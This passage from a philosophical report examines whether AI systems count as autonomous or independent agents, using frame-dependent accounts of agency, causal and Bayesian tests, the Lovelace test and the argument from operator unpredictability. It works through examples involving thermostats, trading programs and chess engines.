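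Tollon's objection to Johnson is strong, but it doesn't apply to every moral sense of autonomy. The accounts of Frankfurt, Christman, and Hooker and Kim are compatible with determinism, so anyone who uses them can compare the courier with the robot without first settling whether the courier has free will. Tollon himself mentions more naturalistic accounts, such as those that define autonomy as the ability to act on one's own aims or to act free of coercion.

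Tollon also doubts the engineering sense of autonomy. Drawing on the computer scientist Richard Alterman, he points out that developers prepare a system, run it, find an error, fix it and run it again. If credit for the system's intelligence belongs largely to this joint work, he thinks calling the design autonomous is misleading. This shows that people contribute a great deal to what a machine can do, but not that the machine needs them during a particular run. Engineers who call a machine autonomous usually mean that it can complete the run without them. A courier also owes her skills to teachers and her health to doctors, but she can still make tonight's delivery alone. Tollon allows that "autonomous" may suit our *descriptions* of a system even if it doesn't suit the way people design one.

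## Does being an agent depend on how an observer describes the system?

If the word "autonomous" can fit a description of a machine without fitting how people built it, then whether the machine is an agent at all might also depend on the description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought something like this. He distinguished three stances people can take towards the same system. From the physical stance, we predict what it will do from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we predict this from how it is designed to work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer usually takes the intentional stance. She expects it to protect its queen because she treats it as wanting to win, and studying its circuits would not help her predict its moves.

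On this view, it makes sense to call a system an agent if the intentional stance is useful for predicting it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets Dennett as claiming, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. That would complicate the dispute about autonomy, because two people could disagree about whether a system was an agent at all, let alone an autonomous one.

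### Four choices about one thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. They take four conditions for agency largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. A reference frame is the set of choices an observer makes to check these conditions. For example, whether a thermostat connected to a heater meets each condition can depend on those choices.

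The thermostat is a separate thing that senses the room and sends signals if we draw the boundary around the box on the wall, but the box is only a part, like a person's thumb, if we draw it around the whole heating system. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could be part of the person or part of the world depending on what she is doing with it. Software offers even more choices. If a program processes its inputs with a neural network, the boundary could include the whole network or only its last few layers. A result by Jiang implies that this choice can affect which policy is best for the agent.

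Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include. If we consider only the room's temperature, the thermostat's signal and the heater, the signal seems to start the heating. If we add the engineer who designed the switch and the householder who set it to 20 degrees, the thermostat looks more like an intermediate step. Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall's fall originates in the ball and its operator.

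An observer can find a goal to fit any system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have known since around 2000 that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, because every action is then equally good. An observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. The thermostat has a goal if any goal that fits is enough, but it may not have one if the goal must describe it more simply than its mechanism does, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" is hardly simpler than "below 20, switch on".

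The thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation. It doesn't adapt if only a change in its rule counts, because it always responds to 17 degrees in the same way. Two observers could therefore agree about every wire and temperature reading and still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't formally define a reference frame or prove that agency depends on one, and they name both as the next steps. They expect their conclusion to hold however people end up defining agency, but they haven't proved this either.

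### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The argument about the source of action relies on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a plug would, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

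Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right to look for cheese. Because of ice on the floor, it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- if it tries to go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
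- if it tries to go left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

The mouse should go right. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The chances of getting the cheese by choosing left or right swap, and the mouse starts choosing left. They also swap if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose three times out of four. The mouse adapts to both changes, so it passes the test.

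Another experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse will no longer adjust to changes in the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat doesn't pass this test on its own. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would turn the cooler on when the room got cold and make the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that when a program is trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally isn't, because it is frozen and would act differently only after retraining. They consider it an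 important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Other definitions leave that process out. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) looks for a way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem in which some facts are hidden. By this method, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting, although its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

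The causal test also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine three people modelling a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, and concludes that the blueprint is a decision whose goal is correct readings. The second leaves out the blueprint and concludes that the thermometer itself is the decision. The third leaves out the readings and concludes that the designer's goal was to produce a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because the three models represent different relationships.

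Abel and colleagues claim that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. This example supports a weaker claim, because all three modellers find a decision somewhere. The thermostat is better evidence for their view, since nothing passes the test in that case unless we count the designers. Kenton and colleagues also warn that grouping variables too coarsely may affect whether their procedure finds an agent. The procedure also wrongly assigns all decisions to one agent when a person and a robot assistant share the same goal.

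### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They assume that we can describe any system either as a device, which responds to inputs according to a rule, or as an agent, which tries to achieve a goal. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour we observe. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of "agent", starting from equal priors of ½:

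P(agent | behaviour) = ½ P(behaviour | agent) / [½ P(behaviour | agent) + ½ P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose we watch a robot cross a room and stop at its charger. The hypothesis that it is trying to reach the charger gives its exact path a probability of 0.08. The hypothesis that it follows a fixed rule for turning at walls gives the same path a probability of 0.02. Then:

- agent: ½ × 0.08 = 0.04
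- device: ½ × 0.02 = 0.01
- P(agent | path) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8

Both likelihoods are low because any exact path is improbable, but the path is four times as likely if the robot is an agent. The answer also depends on the observer's prior. An observer who started with a probability of 0.1 for "agent" would end with 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.018), or about 0.31, after watching the same robot.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that it was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device hypotheses were that it followed a rule for choosing each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, a device was overwhelmingly more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to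 1 that it was an agent. An agent was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach at all. A triangle that moved at random fit neither kind of hypothesis well, but was judged a device with probability 0.92.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. "Agent" explained this path much better than "device" if the agent hypotheses allowed for a change of goal, but "device" explained it better if they didn't. So whether a machine that abandons its goal halfway looks like an agent can depend on which hypotheses the observer considers.

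It is unclear what the 0.8 is a probability of. A 0.8 probability of rain means that it will either rain or not, and that rain is more likely. But Orseau and colleagues think every physical system can be described both by a rule and by a goal, so the 0.8 can't be the probability that one description is true and the other false. They say it measures how much sense it makes, for a given observer, to call the system an agent. On their account, a thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, only reacts to the board, but it is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of numerical weights.

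Kenton and colleagues object that this method relies only on what a system actually does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already takes so little to describe that citing a goal can't shorten the description. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more general doubt about whether we can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by asking if their behaviour is the best way to perform some task. The causal test avoids the problem with the rock but requires experiments or good knowledge of the system, whereas someone who can only watch the system can still use the Bayesian method.

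### Levels of abstraction and missing physical links

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) makes agency depend on a "level of abstraction". This is a set of observables, which are features of a system that an observer has chosen to record, each with a range of possible values. For example, someone tasting a wine might record its colour, acidity and sweetness, while someone buying it would record the maker, vintage and price.

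Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). This sense of "autonomous" is so weak that a swinging pendulum can qualify. They think each property makes sense only at a stated level of abstraction. A rock isn't interactive if we watch it for ten seconds from ten metres away. Over a longer period it counts as interactive, because it absorbs heat by day, gives it off at night, and slowly erodes.

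A noughts-and-crosses machine illustrates how this works for learning. The companion paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), cites a 1961 article by Donald Michie, who built such a machine from about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game. Coloured beads in each box stood for possible moves, and Michie drew one at random to choose the machine's move. He added beads after a win and removed them after a loss, so the machine gradually improved.

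Suppose a computer program does the same job and starts each game by itself. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond and make moves but doesn't see it learn, so at that level it isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent. Someone who watches a hundred games sees it improve and would call it an agent. If she then reads the code, she finds that it was following a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. Floridi and Sanders say that seeing the code of learning software in general shows that it is simply following rules and so isn't adaptive.

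The verdict about the code seems wrong, or at least optional. After someone reads the rule for adding beads, the beads still accumulate and the program still plays differently after a hundred games. The reader now knows why it does. She has reason to stop calling the program "adaptive" only if she thinks a system can't adapt by following a rule, and on that view perhaps nothing that obeys the laws of physics can adapt.

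Carlo Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, connects agency more directly with what a description omits. A gas heats up when it is compressed, whether by a person pushing a piston or by wind pushing air down a mountain. The effect on the gas is the same, and either the person or the wind can be called the agent. Each counts as the agent because we are describing the gas and have chosen to ignore the physical causes that led to the compression.

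Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent, including an "independent agent", whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. This definition differs from the three meanings used in this report and depends partly on our ignorance. But his account also includes a physical condition that doesn't depend on what anyone chooses to ignore. Choosing among N alternatives produces log₂ N bits of information (one bit for two alternatives), and he argues that this requires an increase in entropy. In his model, an agent at the same temperature as its surroundings could not choose anything.

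However, the "agent" in Rovelli's model is a warm body that occasionally passes heat to one of several cooler ones, and it selects one in the sense that the heat goes there. The model may explain how a choice can affect the future without breaking any physical law, but the warm body has no goal and wouldn't pass Kenton and colleagues' test. Rovelli has explained something that agents need but that many other things also have.

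### Does relative mean arbitrary?

One could reply that relative facts are still facts. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100. Her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track, and anyone who gave a different figure for either would be mistaken.

In the causal test, once we have decided which variables to include and whether to count the designers, experiments can show whether anything adapts. With Orseau and colleagues' method, two observers who share the same hypotheses and priors must calculate the same probability. So whether a thermostat is an agent can depend on the frame without being arbitrary.

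Agency may differ from velocity, though, in having no rule for converting between frames. We can convert one velocity into the other by adding or subtracting the speed of the train, so we lose nothing by choosing one frame over another. Floridi and Sanders allow something similar for some levels of abstraction by requiring explicit relations between them. They imagine watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook moving along its column appears to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only the rows would be just as confused, but the two observers together could reconstruct the whole game. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for converting between frames, and they would need to define a frame first.

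Some of the choices in Abel and colleagues' frames also aren't much like choosing whether to measure motion relative to the train or the track. Whether a thermostat "adapts" depends on whether we mean changing its output or changing its rule. Every observer can agree that it changes its output but not its rule, so the word seems to have two meanings, and we could use a separate word for each. The choice of boundary also seems different, because moving the boundary changes which system we are describing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this point about the boundary and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

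They repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary", and the comparison with velocity is less helpful here. Once a frame is fixed, whether a system is an agent is a matter of fact, but that doesn't justify the choice of frame. If every frame were as good as any other, someone could choose one in which a rock is an agent, and nobody could say he had chosen badly. A company could likewise describe its product using whichever frame suited it.

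But calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" may only mean that the system itself doesn't determine it. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, might serve as a principle. Our purposes also limit the choice. We need a model that includes the designers to find out why thermostats suit heaters. But if we want to know whether a machine already installed in a house will cope with a new heater, we should leave the designers out, because they won't be there to redesign it.

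Some systems count as agents under nearly every sensible frame, while others do so only under a carefully chosen one, so the choice of frame matters most in borderline cases. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions will have different effects. A courier who hears that a bridge has closed takes another road, and we can explain this without including her parents or teachers in the model. The thermostat counts as an agent only under some frames, and the rock only under very permissive ones.

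### Goals, parties and frames

Autonomy can be relative to a goal or to another party, which is different from being relative to an observer's frame. The delivery robot that calls a support centre at roadworks can deliver parcels but can't mop floors, and it needs help from the support centre but not from the customer. Once we have settled what we mean by the robot, these facts would remain true even if nobody ever described it.

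Whether we describe a robot as autonomous can depend on what we count as part of it. If we count only the machine in the street, a call to the support centre is an outside intervention. If we include the support centre, the same call is communication within the system, which may need no outside help. The machine in the street is the same under both descriptions, but its maker could truthfully describe the larger system as autonomous while a customer believed that the claim was about the machine at her door.

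Frame-dependence therefore doesn't settle the dispute between the goal-relative and absolute views. Someone could accept that we need a frame to identify an agent and its motivations, and still hold, with Luck and d'Inverno, that within that frame the agent either generates its own goals or doesn't, whatever its task. That view would be relative to an observer's frame but absolute with respect to the task. An engineer who thinks autonomy always depends on the task needs a separate argument, such as that the delivery robot can't mop.

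## Does operator ignorance make a system an independent agent?

A company that runs a share-trading program often can't say what the program will buy tomorrow. The purchases can then look like the program's own decisions, since they don't seem to come from people who didn't know about them. Operator ignorance is the operator's lack of knowledge of what a system will output or has output. The argument from ignorance to independence has four premises and a conclusion:

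1. The operator doesn't know what the system will output.
2. If the operator doesn't know what an output will be, it doesn't come from the operator.
3. If an output doesn't come from the operator, it comes from the system.
4. If an output comes from the system, the system produced it as an independent agent.
5. So the system is an independent agent.

Premise 1 is true of many systems. Which of the others fails depends on what "independent agent" means.

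If an independent agent is a system that acts without intervention, an output "comes from the operator" when the system needs an input from her during the run. Premise 2 is then false. In 2017, two computer ethicists described a program that buys shares in the best company on the market, according to criteria its designers chose. In one version, the program asks its operator to decide when two companies tie for best. Suppose it waits for her to press a key, and the millisecond at which she presses it determines the company. She has to intervene, but she doesn't know what the program will buy.

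A system can also be predictable even though it needs no help. Another version breaks ties alphabetically without help, and anyone who knows which companies have tied can predict the purchase. The ethicists also describe a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers without intervention, with its output determined entirely by its code. An operator who is bad at arithmetic may not know that the last number will be 541, but her ignorance makes no difference to how the program works.

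So the conclusion may be true in this sense, but the argument doesn't establish it. To find out whether the trading program acts without intervention, we have to check whether it needs anyone's input, regardless of what the operator expected.

If "independent agent" means a system with ends of its own, premise 2 is more plausible, because an operator who doesn't know which company the program will buy hasn't chosen that company. But premise 3 leaves out everything else the purchase could have come from, including the designers' criteria, market prices and chance. Premise 4 is weaker still, because an output that begins inside a system need not serve any end of the system's own. People who throw dice don't know what will come up, but the dice still have no ends. The trading program has the goal of buying the best shares because its designers gave it that goal, whether or not anyone can foresee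 a particular purchase.

### Lovelace's claim and Turing's surprises

The idea that what machines can originate depends on what people know goes back to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Those who argue from operator ignorance reason in the opposite direction, crediting the machine with originating whatever people didn't know about.

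Knowing how to order a machine to do something is different from knowing what the result will be. A programmer can order a machine to print the hundredth prime number without knowing which number that is. Lovelace could therefore be right about the orders even if the results often astonished the people who gave the orders.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered two versions of Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work wasn't the growth of a seed that teaching had planted, or the effect of following well-known principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He thought this was false, because machines often surprised him.

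He attributed these surprises to doing too little calculation to know what to expect, or doing it in a hurry. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He thought philosophers and mathematicians overlook such cases because they tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't surprise people, but it doesn't help the argument from operator ignorance, because a surprise that results from a careless calculation is evidence about the person who calculated. Turing expected a critic to say that his surprises reflected no credit on the machine, and he didn't argue that they did. He replied that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a "creative mental act" whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine, and he set the question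 aside as part of the debate about consciousness.

Another of Turing's examples counts against the argument. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a number they hadn't tried. There are about 10¹⁶ such numbers, so at two seconds each, trying them all would take more than 600 million years. But the program was fixed and used only 1,000 units of storage, and Turing knew how it worked. He used it to argue that failing to find laws of human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Similarly, an observer who can't find the rule behind a machine's outputs shouldn't conclude that the machine has stopped following one.

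### One bit of ignorance

In a third version of the trading program, a random number generator breaks ties by producing a digit from 0 to 9. The program buys the first company if the digit is from 0 to 4 and the second if it is from 5 to 9. The generator applies a mathematical function to a starting value, called a seed, which it takes from the computer's clock, so it isn't truly random.

An operator who doesn't know the seed gives each company a probability of ½. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Hers is:

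H = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

A colleague who has the code and the seed can work out the digit before the program runs, so his uncertainty is 0. Now suppose an engineer has the code but knows the launch time only to within ten milliseconds. She tries all ten possible seeds and finds that eight lead to the first company. Her uncertainty is:

H = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

| Person | What the person knows | Probability of the first company | Uncertainty |
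|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The companies have tied | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Engineer | The code and the approximate launch time | 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| Colleague | The code and the seed | 1 or 0 | 0 bits |

The operator, the engineer and the colleague are all waiting for the same run of the same program. If ignorance made the program an independent agent, it would be one for the operator, somewhat less of one for the engineer, and not one for the colleague. The operator's uncertainty would also fall to 0 when she read the log the next morning, and it would be odd if reading the log changed whether an agent had acted the day before.

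Some properties are relative to a person, so a purchase can be unexpected for the operator but not for her colleague, just as a joke can be new to one listener and old to another. But the table supports only the claim that the purchase was unexpected. The colleague's calculation doesn't change whether the program needed someone's input to break the tie, or the fact that its goal of buying the best shares came from its designers.

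The ethicists point out that people can fail to predict a machine for several reasons. They may not know the function inside a random number generator or when it started. They may know the program perfectly but not the circumstances in which it runs. Someone who hasn't seen today's share prices can't predict what even the alphabetical version will buy. If a robot waters whichever gardens in the neighbourhood are dry, its owners may notice that it has gone out and guess that it is in another garden, but not know which.

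### When nobody can predict the output

The argument might seem stronger if nobody could predict the output. Outsiders couldn't predict the output of Turing's Manchester program in practice, and even the people who build learning systems often can't predict what those systems will produce. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers.

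People's ability to predict a program's outputs depends in practice on their time, records and equipment. If a company bought a faster computer and could then predict its program's outputs, the program itself would not have changed. Designers also introduce unpredictability deliberately. To train robotic arms to open doors, Google added small random changes to the arms' movements and kept the movements that worked best. Nobody knew exactly how an arm would move on the next attempt, but the randomness served a goal that Google had chosen.

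A still stronger claim is that nobody *could* know the output without running the system. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result, so that anyone who wants the result has to go through essentially all the steps. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value:

- if the cell to its left held 0, it becomes 1 when either it or the cell to its right held 1;
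- if the cell to its left held 1, it becomes 1 only when it and the cell to its right both held 0.

If the row starts with a single 1 in the middle, the middle cell's first ten values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The rule is easy to apply, but the values look random, and Wolfram conjectures that there is no quick way to find, say, the millionth.

Even if he is right, Rule 30 has no goal and doesn't adjust its behaviour to achieve anything, so irreducibility isn't enough to give a system goals of its own. An engineer with a faster computer could also predict the output by running a copy of Rule 30 for a million steps before the slower machine got there. Irreducibility therefore increases the computation needed for prediction without giving the system any more control over the result.

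Running a copy is a less reliable way to predict machines that respond to the world. An exact copy of the trading program can't show what the original will buy tomorrow, because nobody can give it tomorrow's prices. But in that case the operator lacks knowledge of the market, which isn't part of the program's will, however hard it is to forecast.

Some events may be unpredictable even in principle. The trading program could get its random digit from a beam splitter, a half-silvered mirror that sends each photon down one of two paths. One path gives a 0 and the program buys the first company, and the other gives a 1 and it buys the second. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance which path the photon will take. An exact copy of the machine would choose differently from the original about half the time, so even designers who knew every fact about the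 machine would have one full bit of uncertainty about which company it would buy.

Using quantum randomness instead of the clock leaves the operator as ignorant as possible of a single yes-or-no choice, but it doesn't make the program more independent. Both versions break ties without help and have the goal their designers gave them. If anything, quantum randomness makes it harder to credit the program with the purchase, because the same program in the same state might have bought the other company.

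The ethicists also argue that a machine's unpredictability has limits. Designers decide what kinds of input the machine can receive and what its motors or programs can do. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't predict its path across the carpet but can be confident that it won't climb the walls. Microsoft had to withdraw a Twitter chatbot that had learned racial slurs from users, but the bot could still only tweet.

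These limits are real, but they are easier to state for a vacuum cleaner than for software. The ethicists suggest that a Roomba will never find the square root of 2 if nobody put an operation for finding it into the code. This is plausible because a Roomba's program does one job. But a computer can find square roots by repeated addition and division, so a program that can combine simple operations in new ways can do things that don't appear on any list of those operations. A program that can write and run other programs can, given enough time and memory, compute anything a computer can. Its limits come mostly from which accounts, files and machines its operator lets it use.

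### Can the designer explain the output?

Operators often know less than designers do, so it may be more telling if the designers are at a loss. In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a test of this kind. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, gives a detailed version. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes the Lovelace test if and only if:

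- A outputs o;
- A's outputting o results from processes that A can repeat, and is not a fluke hardware error;
- nobody with H's knowledge and resources, including H, can explain the output from A's design, the knowledge stored in it and its main functions.

H may freeze the system and inspect its parts, and may take months or even a year or two to find an explanation.

This test requires much more than operator ignorance, because a system passes only if its designers can't explain its output, even afterwards. The trading program fails because its designers can completely explain a purchase that depended on a photon, although they couldn't predict it: two companies tied, the detector gave a 1, and the program bought the second company.

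Bringsjord thinks much more impressive systems fail too. He imagines OTTER, a theorem-proving program, settling a question that mathematicians have struggled with for decades, and journalists calling the machine brilliant. OTTER still fails, because its designer can point to the axioms in its knowledge base, its search algorithm and its rules of inference. BRUTUS, a storytelling program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci built, can produce the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." They had read that bizarre images hold readers' attention, so they gave BRUTUS a stock of odd modifiers, including "bleeding", and a grammar for making comparisons with them. Bringsjord credits the sentence to Ferrucci's work on the program, not to any thinking by BRUTUS.

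The blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* quotes an example that explains the condition about flukes. A factory robot mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper, and some designers see the start of a new kind of car. Nobody ordered, predicted or wanted the output, and it turned out to be valuable, but we wouldn't credit the robot with inventing a car. So even people who think an unexplained output can be a sign of creativity don't think the same of one that is merely unexpected.

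Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. The criticism also covers learning systems, since their designers could work out what data had led to the output. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) considers generative models, which produce new text or images after training on large collections of examples, to be closer to passing. It reasons that because these models learn without supervision, there is no expert who can account for what they produce. But the paper also requires the system to be able to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the output as its own.

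Which side is right depends on how detailed an explanation has to be. Engineers can trace every multiplication inside a neural network and say in general terms how training shaped it. If that is enough, Riedl's critics are right and no system passes the test. But if an explanation must identify meaningful steps, as Bringsjord's explanation of BRUTUS does, a network that reads postcodes might pass. It could do so by repeatedly mistaking a certain 7 for a 1, if its designers couldn't say what about the ink misled it. Few people would call that network creative, and even fewer would say it had its own goals.

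Bringsjord connects the test to autonomy, which he understands as free will. He thinks a truly autonomous character in a computer game would have to pass it, and he worries that no artificial agent can. He suspects, though, that games need only characters who *seem* autonomous. His view implies that a system is autonomous only if its designer cannot explain its behavior. But if a psychologist could fully explain why a courier refused to deliver a box of sedatives to a poisoner, by citing the courier's values and how she reasoned from them, the refusal would still be hers. On most philosophical accounts of human self-governance, such an explanation would support her claim to have governed herself.

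Riedl's replacement for the test doesn't depend on what the designer knows. A judge asks for a particular kind of work that meets chosen constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge adds a constraint each time the machine succeeds, and the average number of challenges passed across many judges measures the machine's creativity. This is a better measure of ability, since the machine can't score well just by being obscure. But the judge supplies the goal every time, so a high score would be evidence of goal-relative autonomy in storytelling and wouldn't show that the machine had goals of its own.

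### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

People who associate unpredictability with agency may be thinking of cases like chess. A beginner playing a strong chess program has little idea what it will do next, and the program seems to be pursuing a goal. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses this case to define an agent as cognitively uncontainable in some domain, relative to us, if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or sharply predict what it can and can't do. On the board, the program is uncontainable for the beginner, but it is easily containable in the wider world because the beginner knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

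The beginner can also predict the result. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, and she thinks the program is equally likely to make any of them. Her uncertainty about the next move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. But if she is 99.9 per cent sure that it will beat her, her uncertainty about whether it will win is only about 0.01 bits. She can be this confident because the program chooses its moves for their effect on the result. If she finds a better defence, she should expect the program to change its moves and still win.

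If the beginner instead plays an opponent that picks its moves at random, her uncertainty about its next move is the same 4.9 bits, but she can expect to win. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the creative unpredictability of intelligence is unlike the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator. The two opponents are equally unpredictable to her move by move, so her ignorance can't distinguish them. But she can predict that the strong program will keep reaching checkmate from positions in which most moves don't lead there, and this is her evidence that it has a goal.

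Even a simple machine can take unpredictable steps to a predictable result. Someone who doesn't know tomorrow's weather, or how many guests are coming, can't say when a thermostat will switch the heating on, but she can say that the room will be near 20 degrees. In Turing's example, a program looks for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9² = 81). A program that tries 51, then 52 and so on finds it on the 31st try. One that picks numbers at random, and may repeat itself, needs 149 tries on average. Without the seed, nobody can tell whether the random program will take three tries or three hundred, but everyone can predict that it will stop at 81.

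A predictable result is therefore good evidence that a system pursues a goal, but it isn't evidence of whose goal it is. A programmer chose the number problem and a householder chose 20 degrees. The chess program aims at checkmate because its designers built it to play chess.

### Is agency just the observer's uncertainty?

So far the argument has failed because it infers agency, which seemed to be a fact about the system, from the observer's ignorance. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges this assumption about agency. It suggests that in many cases agency, the capacity to act and make choices, just *is* the observer's inability to explain and predict what something does. If so, premise 4 would be close to true by definition.

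In one of the post's examples, computer users who can't understand a program's behaviour often feel that a hostile mind is opposing them, while the programmer who wrote it sees only bugs. In another, video game characters seem less like agents the better a player can predict them. A nurse told the writer that nurses learn to stay calm with difficult patients by treating them less as agents and more as algorithms in need of debugging. The writer also mentions Omega, an imaginary being in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, who predicts people's choices almost perfectly and to whom humans would be automatons.

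A commenter adds an example from *Brawl*, a competitive fighting game. He became good enough to know how his friends would react in any situation, and playing them began to feel like playing the computer. Then the best player in his state showed him his own habits in a replay and told him he played like a robot.

The trading program doesn't refute this view, because the writer distinguishes randomness from uncertainty. Someone who expects a random result has still made a prediction. The operator who gives each company a probability of ½ knows exactly what kind of process she is dealing with. The writer uses "uncertainty" to mean what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can't make any useful prediction, even a probabilistic one. For example, someone who keeps failing to guess where a tornado will go next may feel that it is hunting them.

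The view explains a good deal about when people *feel* they are dealing with an agent. One commenter argues that people evolved to see too many agents because seeing one where there is none is safer than missing a real one. That would make many of those attributions mistakes. The writer rejects this, replying that agency is relative to the observer and that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency.

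There are counterexamples in both directions to the idea that operator ignorance makes a system an independent agent. Another commenter wrote a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food and predictably finds it. The commenter knows exactly how the robot works, but is still willing to say that it has a limited kind of agency. Conversely, suppose a lift keeps stopping at the wrong floors, and no one in the building can find any pattern until a mechanic discovers a worn relay a month later. The residents might say the lift had *seemed* to have a mind of its own, but they wouldn't say that it actually had one before the mechanic found the fault.

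The gaming examples have another explanation. One commenter notices that the weaker players were predictably *wrong*. They repeated moves that no longer served their goal, and an expert who could follow their reasoning and approved of it probably wouldn't have called them robots. They couldn't adapt to an opponent who had learned their habits. That ability is much closer to the causal test of agency, which is whether something would act differently if its actions had different effects, than it is to unpredictability.

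Like Dennett's view, the post's account of agency refers to an observer. Dennett counts a chess program as an agent because treating it as one helps us predict it, whereas the post counts it as one because its opponent can't predict it. The lift is an agent only on the post's account, because attributing beliefs and desires to it wouldn't have helped anybody guess the next floor.

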